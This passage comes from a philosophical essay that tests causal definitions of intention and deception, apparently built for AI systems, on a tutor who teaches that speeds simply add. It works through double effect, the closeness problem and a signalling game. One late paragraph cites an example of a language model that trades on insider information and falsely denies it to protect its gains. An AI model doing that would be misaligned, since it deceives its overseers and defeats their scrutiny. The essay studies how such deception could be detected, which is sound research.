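To apply the 2024 definition to the speed lesson, we need to know what would happen if the tutor gave the full account but the learner still believed the simple rule. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

A tutor has 100 learners and wants as many as possible to become competent at problems about trains. It can teach either the simple rule or the full account, which includes the exact rule and its algebra. The simple rule would make 90 learners competent. The full account would make 40 competent, all of whom are among the 90. So 40 learners would succeed with either lesson, 50 only with the simple rule, and 10 with neither. The tutor can't tell in advance which learners are in which group, so it gives everyone the same lesson.

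The simple rule also leaves all 100 learners believing that speeds add without limit, while the full account leaves none of them believing this. The tutor knows all these figures and chooses the simple rule.

The policy π is to teach the simple rule, and the reference policy π̂ is to give the full account. Each setting specifies which of the 100 learners the tutor is teaching, and all are equally likely. Each competent learner is worth 1 to the tutor, so we can compare the policies by counting the competent learners under each. The result depends on how the lesson works.

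| How the lesson works | Simple rule | Full account | Full account, with the false belief guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and competence are separate effects | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| The belief produces part of the gain | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Competence comes only through the belief | 90 | 40 | 90 |

In the first row, 50 learners fail to become competent with the full account because they get lost in the algebra, and they would still get lost if they believed the simple rule. Even if we guarantee that false belief, the full account makes only 40 learners competent, compared with 90 for the simple rule. The tutor still has its reason to teach the simple rule, so the false belief is a side effect. The path theorem gives the same answer without arithmetic, because no arrow leads from the belief to competence or to the tutor's utility.

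In the last row, what learners can do depends only on what they believe. Those who believe that speeds simply add will add them and get the train problems right, whichever lesson they heard. Fifty of those who believe the exact rule can't use it. If we guarantee the false belief, the full account makes 40 + 50 = 90 learners competent, so it is as good as the simple rule. The tutor therefore intends the false belief as a means to competence.

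Minimality also determines which learners the tutor intends to mislead. In the last row, 50 learners need the false belief to succeed, 40 would succeed without it, and 10 would fail either way. It is enough to guarantee the belief for the 50 who need it, so the tutor intentionally causes it in those learners, and the same belief in the other 50 is a side effect. If we instead compare the simple rule with silence, and assume that silence would make nobody competent, all 90 learners who succeed need the false belief, so the tutor intends it in all 90.

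The tutor may also dislike causing false beliefs. Suppose each false belief subtracts a tenth of the value of a competent learner. The simple rule is worth 90 − 10 = 80, which is still better than 40. In the last row, the full account with the belief guaranteed for everyone is also worth 80, so the false belief is still an intended means. Ashton says that in law, people can directly intend things they do not find desirable, as long as they aim at them.

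### Acting because of an effect

Philosophers often test for intention by supposing that the outcome would not occur, rather than that it is guaranteed. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, calls this the Counterfactual Test. The agent intended the outcome if its absence would give the agent some reason not to act, or to do something else that would produce the outcome.

Kamm thinks this test sometimes finds intent where there is none. Suppose an army bombs a military facility, knowing that civilians will die and that the community will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. Bombing the facility would be pointless if it were quickly rebuilt, so the army would call off the attack if it knew no civilians would die. In Kamm's view, the army bombs the facility *because* the deaths will occur, but not *in order* to cause them.

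The 2024 definition has the same problem. If only the deaths were guaranteed, leaving the facility alone would not be as good, because the facility would still be standing. Guaranteeing only its destruction would not be enough either, because the community would rebuild it. Guaranteeing both would be enough, so the deaths belong to a minimal set and count as intended.

Kamm's solution is to ask whether the army would do anything more to kill the civilians, even something easy, safe and undetectable, if it found that they had survived the bombing. If not, it did not intend their deaths. In the last row of the table, the tutor probably intends the learner's false belief by this stricter standard too. If a learner finished the lesson unconvinced and therefore unable to do the problems, a tutor that wanted the learner to be competent would presumably repeat the rule or give more examples until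 the learner believed it.

### When the belief produces part of the gain

The middle row is harder. Of the 50 learners who succeed only with the simple rule, 25 would also succeed with the full account if they believed the simple rule. The other 25 would get lost in the algebra whatever they believed. If we guarantee the belief, the full account makes 40 + 25 = 65 learners competent, which is still fewer than 90, so the belief alone does not satisfy condition 2.

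But it could be part of a larger set that is. Suppose we guarantee the belief for the first 25 and competence for the other 25. The full account then makes 40 + 25 + 25 = 90 learners competent, and removing anyone from either group brings the total below 90. Whether the tutor intends the belief now depends on whether this set of two variables, belief and competence, is minimal.

The wording of condition 3 can be read in two ways:

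- On the *wide reading*, a set of variables fails to be minimal if a smaller set would satisfy condition 2 with any choice of settings. Guaranteeing competence for all 50 learners gives 90 without fixing the belief at all. The set is therefore not minimal, and the belief is a side effect.
- On the *narrow reading*, the smaller set must use only the settings already chosen for its variables. Competence was guaranteed for only 25 learners, which gives 40 + 25 = 65 without the belief. The set is therefore minimal, and the tutor intends the false belief in the 25 learners who need it.

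The two readings agree on the other rows of the table. The proof of the path theorem doesn't help to choose between them, because it removes a variable without changing the settings for the other variables, and that step works under either reading.

On the wide reading, whether the tutor intends a belief in some learners depends, oddly, on which other learners it teaches. If it taught only the 25 learners who need the belief, they would become competent only through the belief, and the tutor would intend it. If it also taught 25 learners who just find algebra difficult, the same belief in the first 25 would become a side effect.

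The test's result also depends on how the modeler divides up the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar problem with a student who studies both for good grades and for the job that good grades will bring. Under their definition, she doesn't intend to get the job, because guaranteeing the grades already guarantees the job. If they add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that grades give her, she does intend to get the job.

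We can do the same for the lesson by replacing competence with two variables, one for competence that comes from the belief and one for competence that comes from avoiding the algebra. Guaranteeing the second kind gives 65, guaranteeing the belief gives 65, and guaranteeing both gives 90. The tutor now intends the belief even on the wide reading.

The narrow reading counts too many effects as intended. Take a version of Alice's donation in which helping people is worth 5 to her, the newsletter is worth 1 and the money costs her 3. Donating is worth 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. Without the newsletter it would still be worth 2, so she would have donated anyway. If the help alone were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 5, which is more than donating. The newsletter should therefore be a side effect.

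Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with Alice. If we guarantee both the help and the newsletter only when the coin lands heads, keeping the money is worth half of 5 + 1, which is 3, the same as donating. Keeping the money would be worth only 2.5 if we left the newsletter out of the guarantee, and 0.5 if we left out the help. On the narrow reading, this set is minimal, so she intends to get the newsletter when the coin lands heads.

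Applying the test to one setting at a time would give more plausible results in both cases. For a learner who needs the belief, guaranteeing it makes the full account as good as the simple rule, so the tutor intends the belief. When the coin lands heads, guaranteeing the help is enough for Alice, so she doesn't intend to get the newsletter. But this departs from the 2024 definition, and it ignores that the tutor chose one lesson for the whole group without knowing who needed what.

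### The same lesson with a different verdict

In the first and last rows of the table, the tutor says the same words to the same 100 learners. It foresees the same false belief in all of them, and the same 90 become competent. Yet the false belief is a side effect in the first row and an intended means in the last. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from a transcript of the lesson, because they differ in how learners would do if they heard the full account and believed the simple rule anyway.

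An observer could look for evidence of this. Some learners may already be so sure that speeds add that they keep believing it after hearing the full account. If they do as well on the train problems as learners who heard only the simple rule, that would suggest that the belief produces the competence. The belief would seem to make no difference if they do no better than others who heard the full account. The comparison would be imperfect, since learners who ignore an explanation may differ from the rest in other ways.

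But these results would show how learning works, and the tutor's intent depends on how the tutor thinks it works. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a story about another Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

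What the tutor intends depends on what it believes about its learners, even if it is wrong. It intends the false belief if it thinks they can become competent only by believing that the simple rule holds without limit, even if a warning about spaceships would have left them just as competent. If it thinks the belief makes no difference, it doesn't intend it, even if the lesson works because of that belief. An observer who can't inspect the tutor's model of its learners would have to infer it from behaviour, as Ward and colleagues try to do with language models.

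## Whether the false belief can be separated from the aim

If learners become competent only by believing that speeds add without limit, that belief is an intended means under the causal test. One could still object that the tutor didn't need the rule to be false, since the lesson would have worked just as well if speeds really did add without limit. So perhaps the tutor intended the learner to believe the rule and merely foresaw that the belief would be false.

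Philosophers have long argued about whether people can divide up their intentions like this, mostly in connection with killing.

### The doctrine of double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* starts its history with Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence provided they don't intend to kill. It also quotes a later version by Joseph Mangan, under which an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

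1. the act is in itself good or at least indifferent,
2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one,
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and
4. there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, terror bombing is wrong but tactical bombing may be permissible.

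A harm isn't excused just because it was foreseen rather than intended. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) mentions real merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They were murderers even if they didn't intend anyone's death, because earning a living doesn't justify killing people, even as a side effect.

Foot compares a tram driver with a judge to show why it might matter whether a harm is a means. The driver steers a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. If that man clings to the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver doesn't get out and kill him. The judge frames an innocent man to stop a riot, so he needs the man to die. If the man proves hard to hang, the judge has to kill him another way. Foot eventually explains the difference without the doctrine of double effect, by arguing that the duty not to injure people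 is stricter than the duty to help them. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by arguing that using people as the judge does offensively presumes that they are available for one's purposes.

The doctrine is about what is permissible, while the argument against the tutor is only about whether it deceives. But Mangan's second and third conditions rely on the same distinction between means and side effects as the argument's fourth premise, so any difficulty in drawing it affects both.

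### The man in the cave

Foot illustrates the difficulty with a group of cave explorers. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. Suppose they use a stick of dynamite on him and then argue that they didn't intend his death, "only to blast him out of the cave". They needed the exit clear and would have been delighted if he had somehow survived.

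Foot finds this plea ridiculous. She suggests that the explosion of the man's body and his death may be one event under two descriptions, in which case nobody can aim at one without aiming at the other. If they are two events, they are too close together for the doctrine to treat them differently. But she admits that the doctrine's defenders will have trouble saying how close is too close, which is known as the *problem of closeness*.

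Some people would accept certain pleas of this kind. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against an attacker is to use a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas accept that this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that the flames will kill him.

The problem is that almost anyone can make such a plea. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, traces this to how finely intentions can be divided, since an agent then seems able to avoid intending harm in nearly any situation. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the usual pattern, in which the agent seemed to intend a bad effect but turns out to have intended a neutral effect closely connected to it, and to have foreseen the bad one. For the tutor, the neutral effect is that the learner believes the rule, and the bad effect is that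 the learner believes something false.

### Why the same plea would acquit most liars

In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) describe an ordinary deception. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is sitting nearby. Jack invents a story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear the music.

Jack needs Sam to believe that there is music, but his plan would have worked just as well if a band had happened to be playing. So Jack can also say that he intended the belief and merely foresaw that it would be false. The causal test would support him if the model had a separate variable for whether Sam's belief was false. Nothing Jack wants depends on that variable, so no path of arrows would lead from it to his utility, and under the test he can't have intended it.

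Most liars are in Jack's position. Someone who sells a car by saying the brakes are new needs the buyer to believe it, but would not mind if the brakes really were new. The weak signaller in the earlier game wants the target to think it is strong, and would do even better if it were strong.

A few deceivers need the belief to be false. The spy who leads submarines into minefields needs the crews to be wrong about which way is safe, and a practical joker may want to laugh at somebody's mistake. But a definition that covered only these people would leave out most of what everyone calls lying. So the tutor can't show that it didn't deceive just by pointing out that it didn't need the belief to be false.

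The impression that Jack intends to mislead Sam, while the tutor doesn't intend to mislead anyone, may come from approving of the tutor. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some people might say that a person who diverts a runaway trolley towards a workman intends his death if the aim is to save a rare wildflower, but not if it is to save five workmen. The death is related to the person's goal in the same way in both cases.

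### Intending only that the learner use the rule

The tutor might instead deny intending the belief at all, and say it only wanted the learner to use the rule. Jack could likewise say he only wanted Sam to leave. But he got Sam to leave by making him believe the story, so the belief was one of his means.

Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, makes the same point about Jonathan Bennett's example of a terror bomber who says he needs the civilians only to *appear* dead until the war ends. Fitzpatrick replies that the bomber makes them appear dead by killing them. A miracle might have produced the appearance without the deaths, but the bomber had no control over miracles and dropped ordinary bombs. Similarly, if the tutor gets the learner to use the rule by getting the learner to believe it, the tutor intends the belief.

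A better reply for the bomber is that his means was only to hit people hard enough to make them appear dead. The tutor can likewise say that its means was only to make the learner ready to add speeds. This helps only if being ready to add speeds is different from believing that speeds add.

Under the response test, whether using the simple rule can be separated from believing it depends on the question asked. A learner who applies the rule to two bodies at half the speed of light counts as believing it because they give that answer, so using the rule there is the same as believing it. The train question can't identify a belief, so using the rule to answer it doesn't amount to believing the rule.

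In everyday thinking, a belief lasts between uses and explains them. The learner adds the speeds *because* they believe the rule. If belief and use are distinct in this way, the belief helps cause the use, and a tutor that relies on the belief for this purpose intends it as a means. So the plea works only if the tutor expects the learner to use the rule without needing to believe it, as Elgin's chemists use the gas law. The tutor could have asked for this directly by saying "For trains, just add the speeds."

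### Bennett's test question

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett holds that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs motivate them. He distinguishes the terror bomber from the tactical bomber by asking whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer should be yes for the terror bomber and no for the tactical bomber.

It is unclear which other beliefs should change along with the belief that civilians will die. If only its logical consequences change, the terror bomber still believes that the raid will lower morale, so both bombers go ahead. If each man also revises whatever he would infer from his beliefs about causes, the terror bomber infers that morale won't fall and calls off his raid. But the tactical bomber, who believes that he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, infers that the factory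 will survive and calls off his raid too. Bennett concludes that the right reading must lie somewhere between these two.

The tutor's case has the same difficulty. Suppose the tutor thinks the false belief and competence are separate effects of the simple rule. If the learner weren't going to believe the rule, the tutor might infer that the learner wouldn't have taken in the lesson, and so wouldn't become competent either. It would then change its lesson, although the false belief was only a side effect.

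An intervention in a causal model avoids this, because it changes an outcome and whatever depends on it, but not its causes. If we set civilian deaths to zero, morale doesn't fall but the factory is still destroyed, so only the terror bomber calls off his raid. This works only if the model uses one variable for being dead and appearing dead. If they are separate effects of the bombs, the civilians still appear dead when deaths are set to zero, so morale still falls and the terror bomber goes ahead.

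According to Fitzpatrick, Bennett thought the case of the bomber who needs only apparent deaths showed that the idea of an intended means is too messy to use in deciding how to act. Bennett thinks intentions matter when we judge people for what they have done, but shouldn't guide someone deciding what to do. On this view, the tutor should choose a lesson without asking what it would be intending, although others might ask this afterwards when deciding how much to blame it.

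This doesn't settle whether the tutor deceives. A definition of deception classifies what someone has done, and if it left out intention, it would again need another way to exclude a white object that looks red in red light.

### Causing a false belief or constituting one

Fitzpatrick thinks the concept can be saved. He proposes that a harm is too close to an intended means if the means *constitutes* the harm rather than merely causing it, and the agent knows this. The dynamite blows the man in the cave to bits, and his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed rather than causing it. The explorers therefore can't intend one without the other.

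In another case, a woman cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him and get away, foreseeing that he will die of the wound on Tuesday. The cut causes the death but doesn't constitute it, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. This distinction applies to states of affairs, not acts. Fitzpatrick accepts that her cutting him *is* her killing him, since she did only one thing. If being the same act were enough for intent, Bob would have intended to destroy Alice's car, because his burning down the garage was also his destroying the car.

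Jack fails this test because Sam's belief in music that isn't there is itself a false belief, not a cause of one. The same is true of a learner's belief that speeds always add exactly. If the tutor intends that belief, it intends a false belief, since it knows the rule is false.

But a beginner who has thought only about trains might learn the rule on Monday and first apply it to a spaceship on Tuesday. The mistake about spaceships is then a later effect of the lesson, like the attacker's death, and the tutor can foresee it without intending it. Jack can't say the same of Sam's false belief, because he needs Sam to have it when he gets up to leave.

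Fitzpatrick also discusses a bomber who destroys a whole area to kill one militant, knowing that civilians live there. Destroying the area constitutes destroying the people in it, so the bomber can't call the civilians' deaths a mere side effect, even though they are of no use to him. This suggests a harsher verdict on a tutor that sets out to make a whole class of 100 believe the unlimited rule. Under the causal test, the tutor intends the false belief only in the 50 learners who need it. By Fitzpatrick's standard, it would intend the belief in all 100, because the class believing the rule consists in its members believing it. Fitzpatrick still thinks the area bomber differs morally from a terror bomber, who seeks out civilians because their deaths are useful.

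Critics can object that Fitzpatrick never says exactly when one thing constitutes another. He admits that some cases are borderline, such as wounds that kill within minutes, but replies that we can tell day from night despite dusk. He says borderline cases would matter only if the cases we care about were always borderline, but the tutor's case often is. If nobody can tell whether Monday's belief already covered spaceships, nobody can tell whether the mistake about them was part of what the tutor intended.

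Fitzpatrick also makes an exception for conventions. In one case, a teacher gives a student a failing grade, knowing that under university policy this makes the student ineligible for financial aid. The grade constitutes ineligibility, but Fitzpatrick thinks the teacher can intend one without the other because someone else made the policy. If the teacher then tells the student that the grade won't affect their aid, the statement is false only because of the policy. The exception might therefore seem to allow that the teacher intends the student to believe the statement without intending the belief to be false. Fitzpatrick could answer that although the policy makes the statement false, believing a false statement is having a false belief whatever the policy is.

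### Involving the learner

Quinn tries to avoid the problem of closeness. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether they are harmed as a result. If so, the act is *direct agency*, which is harder to justify than other ways of causing the same harm. On this test, it doesn't matter whether a terror bomber needs civilians to be dead or only to appear dead, because he deliberately involves them in an explosion either way.

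On this account, the belief's falsity need not be part of anyone's aim. Jack gets Sam to believe a story, the tutor gets the learner to believe a rule, and each furthers a purpose by doing so. If the false belief harms the learner, the tutor seems to be in the same position as Jack.

Quinn can distinguish the tutor from Jack because, as Fischer and colleagues explain, he counts only cases that violate a right of the person involved. A learner who asked for a simple lesson may have no complaint, while Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived. But if the tutor's case depends on that same right, we have to know whether the tutor deceives before we can apply Quinn's account. That makes the account unsuitable for a definition of deception, whatever its merits in ethics.

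Fischer and colleagues also argue that the problem of closeness returns for Quinn's account. In a second version of their story, Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing near the coffeehouse and that one of them will kill Sam. The death looks like a side effect of getting Sam out of the library, but Quinn has to call it direct agency. He could avoid this by requiring the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that serves the agent's purpose, since Sam's absence from the library serves Jack's purpose but doesn't kill Sam. Under that requirement, however, the bomber who needs only apparent deaths wouldn't count as a direct agent either, because the actual deaths don't serve his purpose.

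The tutor's position changes in the same way. The learner's having an easy rule for trains serves the tutor's purpose, while the rule's failure at high speeds harms the learner. The tutor is therefore a direct agent only if the extra requirement is dropped.

In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) defend a version of the doctrine that follows Quinn's distinction, so the tutor's case presumably raises the same question for them. No solution is generally accepted. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the problem may be an unsolved dilemma.

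### One variable or three

Suppose again that the learner can become competent only through the belief. Someone building a causal model of the lesson has to decide, before running any test, whether "believes the rule", "believes something false" and "can use the rule" are three variables or one. In Jack's case, the corresponding variables are whether Sam believes the story, whether he believes something false and whether he leaves.

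| How the modeler divides the outcomes | What the tutor intends | What Jack intends |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate variables | Belief and use, but not falsity | Belief and departure, but not falsity |
| Belief and falsity combined | A false belief, and use | A false belief, and departure |
| Belief and use (or departure) combined | Belief with use, but not falsity | Belief with departure, but not falsity |
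| All three combined | A false belief with use | A false belief with departure |

None of these choices separates the tutor from Jack. The causal test gives a definite answer for each row, but it can't be used to decide which row is right, because the variables have to be chosen before the test is applied.

One reason to combine belief and falsity in a single variable is that testing whether an agent intends an outcome requires us to imagine setting that outcome on its own, and we can't do this with falsity. Nobody can make Sam's belief true while he still holds it and the coffeehouse is still silent. A band could turn up, but that would change whether there is music, which is a different variable that Jack's story doesn't affect. Jack doesn't bring about the falsity as something separate from the belief, so it shouldn't have its own variable that he can claim not to intend.

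For the tutor, a more promising division is between believing the rule for trains and believing it for spaceships. A warning about high speeds could remove the belief about spaceships without removing the belief about trains. Only the belief about trains helps the learner with train problems, so the test would count the belief about spaceships as a side effect. No harmless part of Sam's belief would have got him out of the library, and no harmless part of the car buyer's belief would have sold the car, because the sale depends on the false claim about the brakes.

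But this division is justified only if learners can hold the limited belief. If a beginner can grasp only a rule without exceptions, the mistake about spaceships comes with the rule, and separating the two is as artificial as separating the man in the cave from his death. Whether the mistake can be separated from the rule depends on how beginners think, and the tutor's intent depends on how the tutor believes they think.

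But the tutor can't simply choose the most flattering model. Fitzpatrick quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who denied that people can settle what they intend by an inner act of directing their intention. She held that the circumstances and the facts about the means they choose determine which descriptions of their intention they have to admit. Louis ran over a pedestrian without knowing that the man was his uncle, so Ward and colleagues used separate variables for the pedestrian and the uncle. The tutor knows that the rule is false, so it can't appeal to similar ignorance to separate the learner's belief from its falsity.

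## The causal definition of deception applied to teaching

The tests of belief and intent both belong to a definition of deception for AI systems that Ward and three others proposed in 2023. As Sahbane and colleagues state it, a speaker S deceives a listener T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Starace and colleagues give the same conditions, except that they write "decision or action" in the first.

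### The attack-or-defend game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with the game between the signaller and the target. As before, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, and gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. The signaller's utilities are then:

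| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (defend if strong, retreat if weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending is slightly better than honesty. The signaller's other two policies are much worse, at 0.1 for always retreating and 0.2 for retreating when strong and defending when weak. The target has no reason to change its policy either. It only ever sees the signaller defend, so holding back is right 90 per cent of the time, and attacking would be right 10 per cent of the time. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its policy alone. The target never has to carry out its threat to attack a retreating signaller, but the threat keeps a weak signaller from retreating.

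The signaller meets the first condition when it is weak. Honesty is worth 2.8, less than 2.9, but would be worth 3.0 if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore defends to prevent the attack. When it is strong, it doesn't intentionally cause the target to hold back, because the target would also hold back under the honest policy.

The second condition also holds when the signaller is weak, because by the response test the target then falsely believes that it is strong.

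The third condition requires that the signaller not believe it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues write "weak" here, but the argument needs "strong".) The signaller knows its own type, but it defends whatever that type is, so under the response test it has no belief about its type. This satisfies the condition, which only requires the signaller to lack a belief. The signaller therefore deceives the target in the one game in ten in which it is weak.

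### Intending a decision but not a belief

The first condition requires S to intend T's decision, but none of the three requires S to intend T's false belief, which is unusual. Carson's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, does require the deceiver to intend the belief, since the deceiver "intentionally causes y to believe p".

Most earlier logical definitions that mention intention do the same. Heidenreich (2016) reviews several in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*. In one, by Barry O'Neill, i deceives j about p if i intends j to believe p, i believes that p is false, and j believes p. Others leave out intention and require only that i bring about the belief.

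In the attack-or-defend game, it makes no difference whether the signaller has to intend the target's decision or its false belief, because the signaller gets the target to hold back by making it believe that the signaller is strong. But a speaker can intend a decision without foreseeing the false belief behind it. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" because she wants him to come. She means David Lewis, and she assumes that Paul will come to any philosophy talk. Paul comes because he thinks she means C. S. Lewis, and he would have stayed at home if he had known the truth. Steffi intentionally caused his decision, he had a false belief about the subject of the talk, and she didn't share that belief. By the three conditions, she deceived him, even though she didn't foresee the misunderstanding.

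Some philosophers would accept this, because they think people can deceive inadvertently. But Starace and colleagues say the first condition is meant to exclude accidental misleading. The third condition excludes accidents in which the speaker is sincerely mistaken and so shares the false belief, but nothing in the definition excludes accidents like Steffi's.

The conditions also don't require the speaker to have produced the false belief. Heidenreich thinks a deceiver must provide some evidence that leads the listener to it. An estate agent who dresses like an experienced professional hasn't deceived a customer who believes in the agent's expertise only because a friend vouched for it. Suppose an examiner sets a question about a passenger on a train. One candidate learned from an old textbook that speeds add exactly, and would panic and leave the question blank on discovering that they don't.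 The examiner knows the rule is inexact and wants the candidate to answer, and the candidate does. By the three conditions, the examiner deceives the candidate just by setting the question.

### The definition applied to the speed lesson

Let φ again be "the simple rule is exactly right". The tutor would use the exact rule to calculate the speed of a spaceship, so it doesn't believe φ, and the third condition always holds. The tutor wants the learner to answer train problems correctly, and gains nothing from wrong answers about anything else. Observing that φ is false now means seeing the exact rule, without necessarily being able to calculate with it.

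Suppose first that the learner can follow the full account and, when asked for the speed of the passenger on the train, answers 63 miles per hour. If the tutor's alternative was to say nothing, and the learner would then have had no answer, the tutor intends this answer, because silence would have been just as good if the answer were guaranteed anyway. But the learner would also have answered 63 after seeing the exact rule, so under the response test the learner doesn't believe φ. The second condition therefore fails, and the tutor doesn't deceive the learner. If the alternative was the full account, the first condition fails too, because the learner would have given the same answer either way.

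Suppose someone asks the same learner about two bodies that approach each other at half the speed of light each. The learner answers c, but would have answered 0.8c after seeing the exact rule. This learner falsely believes φ, and the tutor may well have foreseen this. But the tutor doesn't intend the wrong answer. Removing the wrong answer from a set of guaranteed outcomes would leave the alternative at least as good for the tutor as before, so a set that contains it can't be minimal. The first condition fails, so again the tutor doesn't deceive the learner.

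The third learner would give up on hearing that the rule is inexact. Asked about the passenger, this learner answers 63, but would have given no answer after seeing the exact rule. By the response test, the learner therefore has a false belief in φ. The tutor intends the answer 63, because giving the full account would have led to no answer, but would have been just as good for the tutor if the learner were guaranteed to answer 63 anyway. The tutor also doesn't believe φ, so all three conditions hold and the tutor deceives this learner.

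| Question and learner | Tutor intends the answer | Learner falsely believes φ | Tutor deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, capable learner | Yes, compared with silence | Not identifiable | No |
| Half the speed of light, capable learner | No | Yes | No |
| Train, learner who would give up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This seems backwards. The tutor counts as deceiving only the learner who needed the simplification. It doesn't count as deceiving the capable learner on either question, even though that learner could have coped with the exact rule and the tutor could therefore have avoided the simplification.

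The same thing happens in the example of the 100 learners, of whom 40 would become competent with either lesson, 50 only with the simple rule and 10 with neither. On a train question, the 40 would answer correctly even after seeing the exact rule, so the test for belief ascribes no belief to them. The 50 would be confused by the exact rule, so the test ascribes a false belief to them, and the tutor intends their correct answers. By the three conditions, the tutor deceives only these 50, even if their false belief plays no part in making them competent, in which case the causal test classifies the belief as a side effect.

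One could blame the response test for this instead of the first condition, but the test reaches the right conclusion about these learners, who by assumption do believe that speeds add without limit. The reason may be poor, since learners who get lost in the algebra behave differently after seeing the exact rule because the algebra is hard, not because they change their minds. If the modeler assumed that anyone who observes that φ is false can also calculate with the exact rule, all 50 would answer 63 and the test would ascribe no false belief to them. But observing a fact doesn't normally make people better at algebra.

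Heidenreich describes a stricter definition by Sklar and colleagues, for software agents that argue with each other, in which an agent lies if it asserts something that its own knowledge contradicts. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Sklar and colleagues suggest that an agent choosing between a truthful but very complicated argument and an easy but dishonest one might find it easier to lie. The tutor faces roughly the same choice, and by their definition it lies to all 100 learners.

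### Moving the intent to the belief

An obvious repair is to change the first condition to match Carson's definition:

1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ.

The weak signaller still counts as a deceiver. Suppose the model has a variable for the target's belief, which depends on the signal and determines whether the target attacks. If the target were certain to believe the signaller is strong, it would never attack, and the honest policy would be worth 3.0. The signaller therefore intends the belief. Steffi no longer deceives Paul, because she didn't intend him to think of C. S. Lewis. The examiner doesn't deceive the candidate either, because an agent can intentionally cause only what its own decision causes, and the candidate's belief came from a textbook.

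The repair makes no difference for the capable learner. There is still no identifiable belief on the train question. The learner does have a false belief on the question about half the speed of light, but the tutor doesn't need that belief, because this learner would have solved the train problems with the exact rule too.

The result for learners who need the simplification now depends on why they need it. The table below compares the two versions for the 100 learners on a train question, where the tutor's alternative is to give the full account.

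| How the lesson works | Learners deceived, original condition | Learners deceived, repaired condition |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and competence are separate effects | 50 | 0 |
| The belief produces part of the gain | 50 | 25 or 0 |
| Competence comes only through the belief | 50 | 50 |

The repaired condition follows the causal test, which classifies the false belief as a side effect in the first row and an intended means in the last. The result in the middle row depends on whether we use the narrow or the wide reading of minimality. If the tutor's alternative is silence rather than the full account, more of the beliefs are likely to count as intended, because the tutor wants the learner to accept some rule.

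The repaired condition can also count a case as deception when the original condition doesn't. Suppose one of the 50 learners in the last row is asked about the bodies at half the speed of light. The learner answers c, but would have given no answer after seeing the exact rule. Under the original condition, the tutor doesn't deceive this learner about φ on this question, because the wrong answer doesn't serve the tutor's aims. Under the repaired condition it does, because it intended the belief that the answer reveals, even though it wanted that belief only for questions about trains. The repaired condition's result seems more reasonable, since whether the tutor deceived someone during the lesson shouldn't depend on whether a later question is about trains or spaceships.

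The repair needs a variable for the learner's belief, because the test of intent in Ward and colleagues works by fixing the values of variables. But the response test treats a belief as a pattern in how the agent acts, not as a variable. If we can guarantee the belief only by making the learner act as though they had observed φ, then on the train question we have to guarantee the answer 63. Intending the belief then amounts to intending the answer, and the tutor still deceives all 50 learners in every row, as before the repair. This may be why the definition refers to the decision.

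The modeler therefore has to add a belief that can stay the same while the answer changes, as when a learner still believes the simple rule but gets lost in the algebra. A learner's answer to one train question doesn't show whether such a belief exists. A definition that relies on this belief is less purely behavioural than the original, although evidence from other learners and other questions could still bear on whether the belief exists.

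Shkolnikov suggests looking for evidence about the speaker instead. A language model may favour a false statement for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. In his stock-trading example, a model that has traded on insider information protects its gains by falsely denying it, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours the false denial but not the false confession, this is evidence that it favours the denial for its misleading effect. If it favours both, it may just tend to get the answer wrong.

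A similar comparison for the tutor would use a learner who already knows that the simple rule fails at high speeds but can't handle the exact one. The simple rule would not mislead this learner, so a tutor that still chose it would evidently value it for being easy to use. If the tutor instead saw no point in teaching the rule to someone who didn't believe it held at all speeds, that would suggest it was relying on the false belief. Under the repaired condition, only the second tutor would likely count as a deceiver.

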